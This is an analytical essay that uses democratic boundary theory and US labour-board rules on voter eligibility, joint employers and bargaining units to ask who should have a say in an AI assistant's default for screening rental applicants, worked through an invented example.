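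Valentini doubts that being bound by a decision gives people a right to a say in it. A householder may have the police remove an intruder without consulting the intruder about the rule against trespassing, and a teacher may set an exam without letting her pupils vote on it.

Applied strictly to a values document, the principle would include hardly anyone outside the developer and the people who work for it. The document sets no rules for landlords or tenants. Its hard rules limit what users can get from the model, but users who dislike the limits are free to use another model.

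*Boundaries of Political Communities and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) argues that democratic theory should be concerned with social power, the ability that shared beliefs give some people to make others act as they otherwise would not. This power can work without orders. Social norms have this effect although no court enforces them, and even if nobody intended it. An AI assistant's default for screening applications could come to work similarly. If applicants generally believed that assistants ranked their forms, they might leave out a gap in employment or a previous dispute with a landlord, and the developer would have changed their behaviour without ever addressing them. Few applicants may believe this now, so the argument would grow stronger as more of them came to expect AI screening.

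### The case against looking for a single principle

Miller separates three questions: who takes part (the constituency), where and to whom the decisions apply (the domain), and which issues the group may decide (the scope). For example, Oxford's city council decides on rubbish collection within the city but has no power over health services. Miller thinks theorists have gone wrong by treating the choice of voters as the whole problem. When the constituency, domain and scope do not fit together, changing any of them may help.

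A developer that had left tenants out of its decision on screening could therefore narrow the decision's domain or scope instead of inviting them in. It could narrow the domain by applying the default only in places whose residents it had consulted. It could narrow the scope by not choosing a default itself and having the model follow guidance from each country's housing authority, which answers to a government that tenants help to elect. The second option would work only where such guidance existed, since the assistant has to do something when a landlord pastes in a dozen forms.

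Valentini goes further and rejects the search for any general principle. She distinguishes who should decide from how they should decide and what the right decision is. She thinks the all-affected principle often applies to how people should decide, meaning that they should usually take account of everyone affected, whether or not those people have a vote. Who should decide depends on the purpose of the activity and on what is feasible. A university might let a whole department, a small committee, or a committee with outside experts choose a new lecturer, and any of these could be right depending on the circumstances.

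She tests the three principles on her own experience in 2016, when she was an Italian living in Britain. She could not vote in the referendum on leaving the European Union or in the US presidential election, and being excluded from the referendum troubled her much more. The all-affected principle cannot explain this, because she expected the American result to matter more to her. She could escape Brexit by moving, as she later did, but she could not escape the effects of US climate policy. Being subject to a country's laws does not explain it either, since she was subject to some laws of both countries. She felt closer to Britain, but that is not enough to explain it, because she had never resented being unable to vote in its general elections. She thinks the referendum troubled her more because Britain could easily have included residents like her, whereas a worldwide US election is not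 feasible, and because the referendum threatened to change the terms on which they had moved there.

This is one person's reaction, and she concedes that EU members always had the right to leave. Still, it points to reliance on the existing terms as a ground for having a say, one that none of the three principles captures. Someone who had built a business around a model's default could make a similar complaint if the developer changed it without asking, though the complaint would be weaker if the developer had always warned that it might.

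Valentini's approach explains the cases better than any single principle does, but it leaves developers a lot of discretion. If the right constituency depends on the purpose of the activity, somebody has to state the purpose of an AI assistant. A developer that described the purpose as serving users would consult landlords but not the people applying for their flats. Fung and Gray describe a modest use of the all-affected principle that would guard against this. The principle can serve as a "tripwire" that gives others reason to investigate when a decision harms someone's important interests and that person has no influence over it, even if the remedy turns out not to be a vote. This would cover the applicants.

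### Six kinds of people

The table applies the all-affected and all-subjected principles to six groups with some connection to a model. The affinity principle has no column because it includes people who belong to the chosen country or culture and excludes everyone else, whichever of the six groups they are in.

| People | Does the choice of default affect them? | Does the values document bind them? |
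|---|---|---|
| Users | Usually, though they can often ask for something else | It limits what they can get, but they have no duty to obey it |
| Customers of a deployer | Usually, often without their having chosen the model | Much the same, with the deployer's own limits added |
| Non-users whom a model judges or describes | Sometimes more than anyone | No |
| People whose writing trained the model | Mainly where a default concerns the use of their work | No |
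| People paid to rate its answers | As much as other people, and more if it changes their work | Yes, if their employer makes them rate by it |
| People not yet born | Possibly, if the choice is hard to undo | Not yet |

Customers of a deployer often have less control over a model, and know less about it, than other users. For example, a person who asks a letting agency's chatbot about a flat may be unable to override the agency's settings and may not know which company trained the model.

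Writers contributed to the model, but the all-affected principle bases people's say in a decision on how it affects them, not on what they contributed. A novelist has a large stake in whether a model will imitate her style, but no special stake in how it handles rental forms. A tenant's old posts on a housing forum may have helped slightly to train the assistant that now ranks her application, but she has a claim to a say in the ranking because she is an applicant. Whether developers should have asked writers for permission or paid them is a separate decision that affects a different group of people.

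The all-subjected principle gives raters a surprisingly strong claim to a say. If their instructions require them to score answers by the values document, they are among the few people who must follow it, and they could lose work for refusing. Valentini's example of the teacher suggests that being bound by the document in this way is not enough to entitle raters to control its content. It better supports giving them a say in their instructions and in what material they have to read.

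People not yet born cannot vote, so somebody would have to represent them. Bowman (2022), in *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory*, summarises Arrhenius's proposal that "guardian angels" vote in the interests of future people. Arrhenius finds that some versions of the all-affected principle then lead to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the largest sum of well-being. This may worry people who wanted only a fair vote, because future people could greatly outnumber the living. The problem is less pressing for most defaults, since developers often revise their values documents and later generations can ask for changes themselves. Future people would have a stronger claim if a choice was likely to last, for example if developers trained each new model on the judgments of the one before.

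In the rental example, the three principles give different constituencies and sometimes different results. If the default binds anyone, it binds the 100 landlords whose requests it governs, and they would choose the fuller help. The 660 people who are landlords, tenants or both have the clearest stake in the choice, and they would reject the fuller help by 580 to 80. An affinity principle that treated the whole population as one community would also lead to its rejection. A nurse applying for the flat from abroad is not among the 1,000, but she may have more at stake than any of them. Only the all-affected principle would give her a say.

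## Who may vote, and which company must answer

To give the nurse abroad a vote, organisers would have to check that she had applied for the flat. They would also need a cutoff for eligibility, because people's stakes vary by degree. Before a union election, the Board decides who can vote using definitions and thresholds that both sides can check against the employer's payroll. It may also have to decide which company the winners can bargain with, because the firm that pays the workers isn't always the one that directs their daily work.

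### Employees and people on the employer's side

Section 2(3) of the *National Labor Relations Act* defines an employee broadly, as "any employee", and then lists exceptions. The exception for independent contractors, who are in business for themselves, has been particularly hard to apply because many workers look like employees in some ways and contractors in others.

In 2019 the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) gave a worker's "entrepreneurial opportunity" more weight than nine other factors in deciding who is an independent contractor, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *NLRB Changes Its Independent Contractor Test Again*. In 2023 the Board returned to an older test, under which employers find it harder to prove that someone is a contractor. The NLRB's *Board Modifies Independent Contractor Standard under National Labor Relations Act* announced the change, which came in a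 case about makeup artists, wig artists and hairstylists at the Atlanta Opera who had asked for a union election. The Board found that they were employees. A wig artist whose job never changed could therefore have had a vote in 2018, lost it in 2020 and regained it in 2024.

The Board's test for independent contractors may change again. In September 2026, its enlarged Republican majority overturned a precedent for the first time, though on a different subject (Law360, *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*). The Labor Department, which enforces the law on minimum wages and overtime, changed its own separate test in November 2026 (Golden, 2026, *DOL flips independent contractor switch back with new final rule*). Many of the raters AI developers find through online marketplaces may count as contractors. If so, they have no right to a union election, although they are among the few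 people whom a values document binds.

Congress also left out supervisors, who use independent judgment to hire, discipline, assign or direct other workers on the employer's behalf. The Supreme Court excluded managers, who make and carry out company policy, in 1974, although Congress had not mentioned them. An employer needs some people who will act for it without divided loyalties, and workers might not speak freely in a union that their boss belonged to.

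A job title doesn't settle who is a supervisor. Security lieutenants at a Florida nuclear plant voted 18 to 0 for a union, but their employer said they were supervisors because they issued disciplinary forms to the guards (NLRB, 2026). The NLRB found that the forms usually covered obvious lapses, and that detailed company policies and higher officials left the lieutenants little to decide. In May 2026 a federal appeals court upheld that finding and the rule that whoever calls a worker a supervisor has to prove it.

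A developer could use similar reasoning to decide who counts as a member of the public. It would exclude people who use their own judgment on its behalf to decide what the values document says, including paid consultants. A cook in the company canteen could still take part as a user or a tenant. To exclude a critic who had once advised it, the developer would have to show what the critic had decided.

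### Thresholds for people who come and go

Anyone in the bargaining unit who is on the payroll during a set period shortly before the election can normally vote. That rule alone would be unfair to people who work irregularly, so the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) has eligibility formulas for them. The parties can dispute which formula applies, as they did at Kodiak Roofing & Waterproofing, a Nevada company whose sheet metal workers petitioned for an election through their union in April 2026. The NLRB's regional official set out the rules in the *Decision and Direction of Election*.

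The union wanted the Daniel/Steiny formula, which takes its name from two construction cases of 1961 and 1992. Builders often hire people for one job at a time, so a worker may be off the payroll in the chosen period and back a month later. The formula gives a vote to anyone in the unit who meets either of these conditions:

- at least 30 working days for the employer in the 12 months before the eligibility date; or
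- some work in those 12 months, and at least 45 working days in the 24 months before that date.

Workers whom the employer dismissed for cause, or who quit before their last job was finished, cannot vote even if they worked enough days.

Kodiak preferred the Davison-Paxon formula, which the Board commonly uses for on-call staff with no fixed schedule. As the NLRB's *Martin Enterprises* explains, the formula gives a vote to those who averaged at least four hours a week (52 hours over 13 weeks) in the calendar quarter before the eligibility date.

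The two formulas can give opposite results. On Kodiak's eligibility date, 14 May 2026, a roofer who had worked 40 days the previous summer and none since would qualify under Daniel/Steiny but not under Davison-Paxon. A roofer who had worked one five-hour shift a week from January to March would qualify under Davison-Paxon, which requires no more than that weekly average, but the 13 days worked would be too few for Daniel/Steiny. The official chose Daniel/Steiny because Kodiak did a substantial amount of construction work, although the company denied being part of the construction industry.

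Both formulas estimate whether a person has a continuing connection with the job, using figures on past work that a payroll clerk can look up. They don't measure how much an election matters to that person.

### A minimum of use for a model's users

A developer could count the days on which people used its assistant, just as some ride-hailing laws set a minimum amount of work for an "active driver". The Daniel/Steiny figures are easy to apply to assistants. Davison-Paxon counts hours, which are less suitable because an assistant can spend a long time on a request that took a minute to type. A version of it might instead require an average of one day of use a week, or 13 days in the last quarter. The table applies both rules to four invented people.

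| Person | Days of use | 30 days in 12 months, or some use in 12 months and 45 days in 24 | 13 days in the last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting agent who uses the assistant every working day | About 230 a year | Can vote | Can vote |
| Landlord who lets one flat each summer | 6 last year, 6 the year before | Cannot vote | Cannot vote |
| Graduate who used it for a thesis and has nearly stopped | 10 last year, 60 the year before | Can vote | Cannot vote |
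| Tenant whose form three landlords pasted into it | None | Cannot vote | Cannot vote |

The landlord cannot vote under either rule, although the screening default matters to him every summer. Lowering the first threshold to five days a year would let him vote. But the tenant has never used the assistant, so any minimum amount of use would exclude her, and having no minimum would let everyone in the world vote.

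The result also depends on what counts as use. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 people in the rental example pass the first rule: 50 who are only landlords, 140 who are only tenants, 30 who are both and 80 who are neither. If each group divides as before, the narrower default wins by 195 votes to 105, because many tenants qualify by using the assistant for other things. If the developer counts only the days people use the assistant for letting property, and only the 80 landlords pass, the fuller default wins by 65 to 15. Both rules sound neutral, but a developer that could guess how people would vote could choose the rule that favors the result it wants.

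Working days are a reasonable measure of an employee's stake because pay, hours and safety affect her on every one of them. An applicant's stake depends more on how often landlords run her forms through the assistant. A better rule for this default would therefore admit landlords and anyone who had applied for a rented home in the past 24 months. The nurse could prove her stake with the agent's reply to her application. Applicants who got no reply would find this harder, and few applicants could prove that a landlord had used an AI model at all. The developer might find their names in the forms that landlords had pasted in, but only by searching private conversations for the details of people who had never agreed to this.

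### Checking who is on the list

At Kodiak, the employer had two days to provide a list of eligible voters with their job classifications, home addresses and any personal email addresses and telephone numbers it had. Nobody could use the list for unrelated purposes. Workers voted by post because their building sites could be 200 miles from the company's base. A ballot was void if its envelope was unsigned.

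An AI developer would have to identify voters from a list of accounts rather than a payroll. One person may have three accounts, and ten people in an office may share one. If voting required a minimum amount of use, an automated account, through which a program sends requests all day, would qualify more easily than a person would. Raising the minimum to exclude casual users would therefore increase the share of automated accounts among those still eligible.

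The developer would need a separate way to check that each voter was a different person. Requiring a payment card would exclude many people who use a free version, and a well-funded campaign could still buy extra subscriptions. Official identity documents would be more reliable, but some people have none and others would not want to show them to an AI company. An outside body could check the documents and tell the developer only that each voter was real and had voted once. It could check the tenants' evidence in the same way.

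Some doubtful votes would remain. In union elections, officials set challenged ballots aside and investigate them only if they could change the result. In a 2014 election at a California recycling plant, workers voted 73 to 17 for the union, with 29 ballots challenged, according to the NLRB's *Browning-Ferris Industries of California, Inc* (2026). Even if all 29 had been votes against, the union would have won 73 to 46. In the 195 to 105 vote on the rental default, the organisers could similarly ignore up to 89 suspicious ballots. This works only while suspicious ballots are few, and someone could produce thousands with a program that opens accounts.

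### When a second company counts as an employer

The recycling workers' victory left open which companies they could bargain with. Browning-Ferris ran the plant, but another firm, Leadpoint, employed about 240 people there to sort the waste, clear jammed machines and clean the building. In July 2013 their union asked to bargain with both companies as joint employers.

Leadpoint hired the workers, provided their benefits and decided who worked at which conveyor belt. Browning-Ferris decided how fast the belts ran and when they stopped for breaks. Its managers told whole lines of workers to press the emergency stop less often. Under its contract, Leadpoint needed permission to pay workers more than Browning-Ferris paid its own staff for similar tasks.

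In 2015 the Board decided that Browning-Ferris was a joint employer. It held that a company's control over workers could count even if the company exercised it through an intermediary, or had the right to control them but never used it. The Board found it "difficult to see how Leadpoint alone could bargain meaningfully" about matters such as breaks, safety and the speed of work. Browning-Ferris refused to bargain, and the case went to a federal appeals court. The court largely approved the new standard but sent the case back for the Board to clarify its limits. In 2020 the Board ruled for the company, and the court later sent the case back again.

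On 23 February 2026, more than twelve years after the union's petition, the Board again found Browning-Ferris to be a joint employer. Following the court, it explained that a customer may become an employer by controlling the manner and details of the work, but not by setting objectives in a contract or checking the results. The Board relied mainly on instructions Browning-Ferris gave directly, so the company might have lost even under a stricter standard. However, a regional official who applied a stricter standard in 2013 had ruled in the company's favour.

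The decision applies only to this dispute. Newer cases fall under the Board's 2020 rule. The Board tried to replace that rule in 2023, but a federal court in Texas struck down the replacement before it took effect. On 27 February 2026, the NLRB's *Withdrawal of 2023 Standard for Determining Joint Employer Status* (2026) put the 2020 text back into the regulations.

Under the current rule, a second company is a joint employer only if it has and uses "substantial direct and immediate control" over at least one of eight things: wages, benefits, hours of work, hiring, discharge, discipline, supervision and direction. Occasional control is not substantial. Indirect control and unused rights to control can support other evidence of joint employment but cannot establish it alone. The side claiming that the second company is a joint employer must prove it. *NLRB Formalizes Joint Employer Rule*, by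 Eskenazi, Stern and Goyal, explains that a union has asked a federal appeals court to reject the requirement that a company actually use its control. Congress has been considering bills that would take the question away from the Board.

The rule made a difference at PeaceHealth, which runs hospitals in Washington state. A staffing firm called Sound supplied two of them with about 29 doctors and other clinicians, who voted in June 2024 to join a union. A regional official had found that PeaceHealth was their joint employer. On 30 April 2026, the NLRB reversed that finding on every point (*South Sound Inpatient Physicians, PLLC, and Joint Employer PeaceHealth*, 2026).

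PeaceHealth had taken part in at least one job interview, but the union had not shown that PeaceHealth chose whom to hire. PeaceHealth also required certain ways of keeping patients' charts and influenced how many patients each clinician saw. The Board regarded this as telling clinicians what to do, not how to do it. Sound had told its staff that they would get no pay rises until PeaceHealth signed new contracts, but the Board said that any company's contracts limit what it can afford to pay. PeaceHealth required malpractice insurance but did not choose the amount. The Board contrasted this with a 2023 case in which Google had set benefits for workers at a contractor, Cognizant, by requiring eight paid sick days a year and 12 weeks of paid parental leave.

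The ruling ended PeaceHealth's duty to bargain, according to Bloomberg Law's *NLRB Frees Washington Hospital From Joint Employer Bond to Union* (2026). It also put the vote in doubt. In May, Sound asked the Board for a new election because the clinicians had voted assuming they would bargain with both companies, a labour-relations consultancy reported in LRI Online's *Friday Five* (2026).

### Developer, deployer and landlord

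Suppose a letting website builds the AI assistant into its service. Applicants who dislike how the assistant treats their forms need to know whether to complain to the website or to the developer. By analogy with the 2020 rule, the answer depends on which company actually decides how the model handles applicants.

If the website gives no instructions on the matter, the developer's default decides, and the developer should answer for it. The default's effect is regular and direct, since it operates every time a landlord pastes in a form. If the website tells the model to score applicants out of ten and take off points for gaps in employment, the website has decided how the model does the work and should answer for the scores. An instruction to "help landlords with their applicants" would be closer to what PeaceHealth did, since it sets a task and leaves the method to the model's training.

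The two standards differ most over power that the developer has but doesn't use. The developer could forbid deployers to score applicants, or close the website's account. Under the 2020 rule, this unused power would not be enough to make the developer answerable for the website's scores, but under the 2015 standard it would count against the developer. The 2020 rule would spare developers from having to negotiate over every product that anyone builds with their models, but it would also reward them for staying out of problems they could easily fix.

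An agreement with only one of the companies might achieve little. If the developer promised tenants a narrower default, the website could override it. If the website promised never to rank applicants, landlords could take their forms to another site. The tenants would need promises from both companies. Even then, a landlord could ask for a ranking himself unless the developer turned the default into a hard rule.

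Putting the burden of proof on applicants would be particularly hard on them. At PeaceHealth, the Board decided without seeing the contracts between the two companies because nobody had put them in the record. Applicants would know even less, since they normally can't see a website's instructions or a developer's training methods. Employees also start with at least one employer who must bargain, whereas applicants who failed to prove either company's control under a strict test would have nobody to bargain with. A process for AI could instead presume that both companies were answerable until one produced documents showing it had no part in the decision.

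Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can run the model and train it further. The developer cannot then change other people's copies. Its licence may forbid tenant screening, but if it never enforces the licence, that ban is like the unused rights in the 2020 rule. A company that retrains its copy to rank applicants has taken over the decision and is responsible for it, much as Browning-Ferris was responsible for the speed of its conveyor belts and their manufacturer was not.

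Many people will run such a model without changing it, so the developer's default will remain in copies it no longer controls. Tenants could still influence the developer's next model, but they would have needed a say in the current one before its release. If a landlord runs the model on his own computer, there is no account to count and no deployer for tenants to complain to, so tenants would have to rely on housing law.

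## Drawing the group by community of interest

Once the Board has settled who counts as an employee and which company is responsible as the employer, it decides which employees belong together by looking for a community of interest among them. Since 2011 it has switched back and forth between two tests for whether a proposed group can leave out other employees, and its new majority may change the test again.

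### Any appropriate unit will do

Under section 9(b) of the *National Labor Relations Act*, the Board decides "in each case" which bargaining unit will give employees "the fullest freedom" to use their rights. The Board may consider how far a union has already organised the workers, but under section 9(c)(5), added by Congress in 1947, this cannot be the controlling reason for a unit's boundary. A union therefore cannot define the unit simply as the workers who support it.

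The Supreme Court gave two reasons in 1971 for requiring a community of interest: a group that has one can bargain coherently, and a minority with different work does not disappear into a much larger unit. The NLRB's *American Steel Construction, Inc* (2022) gives eight factors for judging what employees have in common. The Board considers whether they:

- work in a separate department;
- have distinct skills and training;
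- do distinct jobs, with little overlap;
- do work that depends closely on other employees' work;
- have frequent contact with other employees;
- swap jobs with other employees or fill in for them;
- have distinct pay and conditions; and
- have separate supervisors.

The Board has no formula for weighing these factors. Andrew Strom, a lawyer for the union American Guild of Musical Artists, complains that the Board has never said how many must favour a unit. He describes a casino where 60 poker dealers wanted a unit apart from 180 dealers of craps, roulette and blackjack. The Board refused because all the dealers ran betting games for customers. Strom objects that, by this reasoning, everyone who works at a hospital does the same job, caring for patients.

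Several units can be appropriate in the same workplace, and the Board need only find that the proposed unit is one of them, not that it is the best. A unit that covers a whole company or a whole plant is presumed appropriate unless shown otherwise.

A union normally starts by requesting an election in a unit it has chosen, and the employer can accept that unit or argue for another. According to a weekly summary by the NLRB (2026), the Board said in July 2026, in a case about a DaVita dialysis clinic in California, that the union does not have to produce evidence that its unit is appropriate. Under the current test, an employer who wants more people in the unit has to prove that they belong there.

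### Eight ironworkers in Michigan

In November 2020 a union asked to represent the field ironworkers at American Steel Construction, a company in Livonia, Michigan. There were eight of these ironworkers, according to the NLRB's public docket for the case, *American Steel Construction*, and they worked mostly at other companies' building sites. The company replied that the smallest appropriate bargaining unit also had to include the painters, drivers and fabricators at its shop.

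The Board's regional official applied a test from PCC Structurals, a 2017 decision that the Board had refined in 2019 in a case about Boeing. It has three steps:

1. Do the employees in the proposed unit share a community of interest with one another?
2. Do the employees left out have distinct interests in bargaining that outweigh what they share with the unit? If not, the unit is too small.
3. Does the unit fit the Board's earlier decisions about the same industry?

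The ironworkers passed the first step but failed the second because the official found that they did not differ enough from the shop staff, according to the NLRB's *American Steel Construction, Inc* (2021). The union disputed how much weight she had given to movement between the two groups and to the links between their work. The union did not want to represent a larger group, so she dismissed the petition and the ironworkers did not get to vote.

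In December 2022 the Board voted 3 to 2 to bring back a test from Specialty Healthcare, its 2011 decision about nursing assistants at a nursing home. The restored test, which now takes its name from American Steel, also has three steps:

1. Do the employees in the proposed unit share a community of interest with one another?
2. Can others readily identify them as a group, for instance by their jobs, department or place of work?
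3. If someone argues that other employees must join, has that party proved that those employees share an "overwhelming" community of interest with the group?

Shared interests are overwhelming only if they "overlap almost completely". The Board leaves people out if their differences from the group are more than minimal. It still follows its earlier rules for particular industries, so the two tests differ mainly in how distinct from the group the people left out must be.

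Suppose the ironworkers and the shop staff had the same benefits and sometimes filled in for each other, but had different skills, supervisors and places of work. The ironworkers could have their own unit under American Steel, because these differences are plainly more than minimal. Under PCC Structurals, the answer would depend on how the Board weighed the shared benefits and the filling in against those differences. The Board sent the actual case back to the regional official to decide whether the ironworkers passed the restored test, and the official issued a new decision in August 2023.

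### The case for small units and the case against

The majority in American Steel, led by the Board's chairman, Lauren McFerran, argued that the employees who ask for a union are the ones using their rights. Larger units are often harder to organise, especially if the added employees have shown no interest in a union, so requiring a larger unit can leave those who asked without one. The smaller unit's contract will not set the pay or conditions of the employees left out, who can later organise separately, vote to join the unit, or do neither.

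The argument for a larger unit also usually comes from the employer, since the employees left out are not parties to the case. The Supreme Court said in 1996 that the Board may be suspicious of an employer who claims to champion its workers. Strom thinks anti-union employers typically ask to add just enough opponents of the union to the unit to defeat it. He compares this to a candidate in Houston who discovers that her district includes all of Texas.

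The two dissenting members, Marvin Kaplan and John Ring, replied that the Board must also protect the people left out. They thought bargaining would be stable only if units fit the way work is organised. For example, a strike by eight ironworkers might leave a shop full of fabricators with little to do, even though the fabricators had no vote on the union. Kaplan and Ring pointed to units that the Board had approved under Specialty Healthcare, including a separate unit of teaching fellows in each of nine Yale departments and a unit covering one of eleven sales departments at a Macy's store.

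Critics also object that by choosing small units, unions can organise at businesses where most employees may not want a union (Congressional Research Service, *NLRB Reinstates “Overwhelming Community of Interest” Collective Bargaining Unit Standard*, 2023). Spencer (2022), of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, argues that a unit traditionally included all the employees for whom the union's bargaining would be relevant. This reading would leave little room for the crafts and subdivisions that Congress expressly allowed, because bargaining by almost any group is relevant to its colleagues.

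In American Steel, the majority cited a report filed by the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, in which Professor John-Paul Ferguson found that unions' win rate did not change under Specialty Healthcare. But unions tend to ask for elections they expect to win under whatever test applies, so their win rate could stay the same even if the new test helped them by letting them hold elections in many more small units.

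PCC Structurals can produce extreme results in the other direction. The case concerned about 100 welders, whose employer wanted a unit of 2,565 people, according to the NLRB's *Board Overrules Specialty Healthcare, Eliminates “Overwhelming Community of Interest” Standard*. The Board changed the test without deciding whether the welders passed it. In the Boeing case, 178 technicians had their own building, their own supervisors and much higher pay than other employees, but the Board ruled that they could unionise only in a unit of about 2,700. McFerran, then in the minority, counted six of the eight factors in the technicians' favour. A union can hardly predict which units will pass if six factors out of eight may not be enough and the Board does not say how it weighs them.

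Outcomes under American Steel are easier to predict because the Board does not have to balance every similarity against every difference. But this also means the Board gives less attention to the people left out. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the unit's contract affects them.

### Where the law stands at the end of 2026

American Steel is still the Board's test. No known decision has overruled it as of early December 2026, but the members who could do so have avoided endorsing it.

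In March 2026 the Board upheld a unit of ships' officers at Alaska Tanker. The regional official had relied on American Steel, but the Board relied on its general rule that units of seagoing workers should cover the whole fleet, according to a weekly summary by the NLRB (2026).

On 20 July, in *Auto-Chlor System of Washington, Inc*, the NLRB did apply American Steel, to a company whose production staff mix and handle chemicals. The employer wanted them in a unit with its sales and service staff. The two groups' pay and conditions overlapped significantly, and their work was highly integrated. But the production staff had their own duties and appeared to deal mostly with one another, and most movement between the groups was permanent, which gave little support for combining them. The Board found more than minimal differences between the groups and left the production staff out of the unit.

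James Murphy, the chairman, and Scott Mayer, another Republican, applied the test only "for institutional reasons" and took no view on whether American Steel was right. Mayer thought the employer had raised enough doubt for a full review even under this test.

The institutional reasons probably include a tradition that three members must agree to overrule a precedent. According to *A New NLRB Majority*, by the law firm Taft, this is why two Republicans left the most controversial Biden-era decisions alone for most of 2026. On 7 August the Senate confirmed a third Republican, James Macy, and reconfirmed David Prouty, who had voted with the majority in American Steel. Republicans now hold three of the four filled seats.

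Lawyers disagree about whether the new majority is likely to overrule American Steel. Fisher Phillips' *The NLRB Will Soon Have Its Third Republican Vote* discusses it among the rulings at stake, but Taft does not include it among the seven it thinks most likely to be overruled. The Board's General Counsel also left it out when she listed precedents she wanted the Board to revisit. Her omission is only weak evidence that American Steel is safe, because Carey (2026), in *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*, warned that her list was incomplete. Her office also mostly prosecutes unfair labour practices, while unit disputes usually reach the Board when an employer or union asks it to review a regional official's decision.

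The courts could also intervene. Eight federal appeals courts upheld Specialty Healthcare, but that was when courts deferred more to agencies' readings of the law. The Supreme Court ended much of that deference in 2024, and in July 2026 an appeals court rejected another of the Board's rules after reading the Act for itself. But Congress expressly gave the Board the job of choosing units, which may protect American Steel from a similar ruling. Congress could also set the test by law, but a bill to require something closer to the PCC Structurals test failed in four successive Congresses.

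### Fixed units for hospitals

The Board sometimes sets units by a general rule rather than from the facts of one workplace. Its 1989 rule for acute-care hospitals fixes eight units, including one for registered nurses, one for doctors and one for guards. The rule allows other units only in extraordinary circumstances or where they already exist.

The American Hospital Association challenged the rule and lost in the Supreme Court in 1991. The Court held that the Board could apply a general rule and still decide "in each case", as long as it resolved any dispute about the unit. In July 2026 the same association urged the Board to keep the rule for the sake of legal clarity (Gooch, 2026, *AHA urges NLRB to uphold decades-old hospital bargaining unit rule*). Hospitals evidently came to value knowing the unit boundaries in advance, even though they had once opposed them.

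A fixed list helps less when a group falls partly outside it. A union asked to represent about 400 nurse practitioners, physician assistants, midwives and clinical nurse specialists at Essentia Health, who worked at sites including nine hospitals and about 51 clinics. The hospital rule doesn't cover clinics, but Essentia argued that it still applied and that the unit had to include every professional employee at those sites. The regional official disagreed and approved the union's unit under American Steel. The employees voted overwhelmingly for the union.

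On 15 July 2026 the NLRB called for briefs on which standard should govern such mixed units. In *Essentia Health and Minnesota Nurses Association* (2026), the Board said it would not decide whether to overrule American Steel, because Essentia had not asked it to. Prouty would have let the result stand, because a review would prolong the employees' uncertainty about who represented them.

A values document could have fixed constituencies as well. For housing, a rule might always recognise landlords as one group, and tenants and applicants as another. Nobody could then redraw the groups after guessing how a vote would go. But some cases would not fit, as Essentia's clinics did not. An assistant that checked applicants' credit as well as their rental forms would also affect borrowers and banks. Somebody would then have to decide whether the housing groups could still settle the assistant's default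 behaviour.

### Adding newcomers without a vote

A unit may also grow after its members have chosen a union. If a company opens a new workshop or creates a new job, the union might say that the existing contract covers the people doing that work. Adding them to the unit without a vote is called accretion.

The Board allows accretion only if the newcomers share an overwhelming community of interest with the unit and have little or no identity as a separate group. It gives particular weight to whether employees move between the old and new jobs and whether they have the same supervisors. The test is strict because accretion gives newcomers a representative they did not choose.

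In American Steel, Kaplan and Ring complained that the majority had wrongly borrowed the word "overwhelming" from accretion. The majority replied that the question was similar in both settings, namely whether some employees are too like the unit's members to leave out. This is true, but in accretion the strict test protects newcomers from being added to a unit without a vote, while in a dispute over a new unit it protects the people who proposed the unit and denies a vote to those it keeps out.

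Suppose landlords and tenants had agreed on a default for letting flats, and the letting website then extended its assistant to student rooms. Many student applicants have their own concerns because they have no rental history and rely on a parent's guarantee. Under the Board's approach, the tenants' agreement would not apply to them unless they were asked. At present, developers extend a values document to more people without a vote whenever a new deployer starts using the model.

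### Three proposals for the screening default

Suppose an outside body does the Board's job for the screening default in the invented rental example. It receives three proposals for the constituency: the 80 landlords who regularly use the assistant for letting, the 600 tenants, or all 1,000 people. The table compares the landlords with the tenants on the eight factors, adapted to the default.

| Factor at work | Equivalent for the default | Landlords and tenants |
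|---|---|---|
| Department | Their role when dealing with the model | Different: landlords type the requests, and tenants appear in them |
| Skills and training | Knowledge of the assistant | Different: a tenant may not know that a landlord used one |
| Job | Their part in letting a flat | Different: landlords choose and tenants apply |
| Dependence on others' work | Whether one side's part depends on the other's | Connected: a ranking requires a landlord and applicants |
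| Contact | How often they deal with each other | Connected: they deal with each other throughout a tenancy |
| Movement between jobs | How many people are in both groups | Mostly different: 50 of the 80 landlords and 570 of the 600 tenants are in only one group |
| Pay and conditions | What the default does to them | Different: landlords can override it and tenants cannot |
| Supervisors | Who controls the model | Connected: the same developer does |

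Five factors separate landlords from tenants, and three connect them. Under American Steel, the landlords' proposal would pass. A tenants' association that wanted tenants included would have to prove that the two groups' interests overlap almost completely, which it could not do. PCC Structurals would probably give the same result, because landlords and tenants want opposite things from the default, which is a good reason for separate units.

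The tests are more likely to give different results if the developer objects. Suppose the talks cover the whole values document, and the developer says that the smallest appropriate group is all 300 regular users. Landlords share other users' interest in accurate answers and privacy, but they also use the assistant to write adverts, check references and compare applicants. These differences are more than minimal, so under American Steel the 80 landlords could form their own group, and they would choose the fuller default by 65 votes to 15. Under PCC Structurals, the body could well decide that these differences do not outweigh everything the landlords share with other users. All 300 would then vote, and the narrower default would win by 195 to 105. If the talks covered only the screening default, the landlords' special concerns would count for more, and they might form their own group under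 either test.

The tenants' proposal would have to change even under American Steel. Some of the 340 people who are neither landlords nor tenants may be looking for their first rented home. Their forms go through the same screening as those of tenants applying for flats, so a landlords' association could prove that the two groups' interests overlap almost completely, and the body would have to add these first-time renters to the group. This would hardly help the landlords, since tenants alone would reject the fuller default by 580 to 20.

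Neither test helps with the proposal to include everyone, because both are for deciding whether to add people and nobody is left to add. If the body treated this group like a company-wide unit, it would presume that the group is appropriate. That presumption makes sense at work, where everyone has the same employer, but some of the 1,000 may never have anything to do with the model. Landlords could also argue that their preferences would count for little in such a large group.

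All three groups might therefore be appropriate, and the body would not have to choose the best. If it took up the first acceptable proposal, landlords would get the fuller default by applying first, and tenants the narrower one. But by analogy with section 9(c)(5), a landlords' association could not propose only its own members if membership were all that set them apart from other landlords.

Separate units work better for pay than for a model's defaults. A company can give its ironworkers a rise and leave its painters' pay unchanged, but an assistant cannot both rank a tenant's form and decline to rank it, so an agreement with landlords would also decide what happened to tenants. McFerran's assurance that a contract does not set terms for people outside the unit would not reassure them. The dissenters' concern for those left out is stronger here than it was for the shop staff, but a single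 group would leave landlords with almost no chance of winning. The body could recognise both groups and require the developer to bargain with each, but it would then need a way to settle the default if the groups disagreed.

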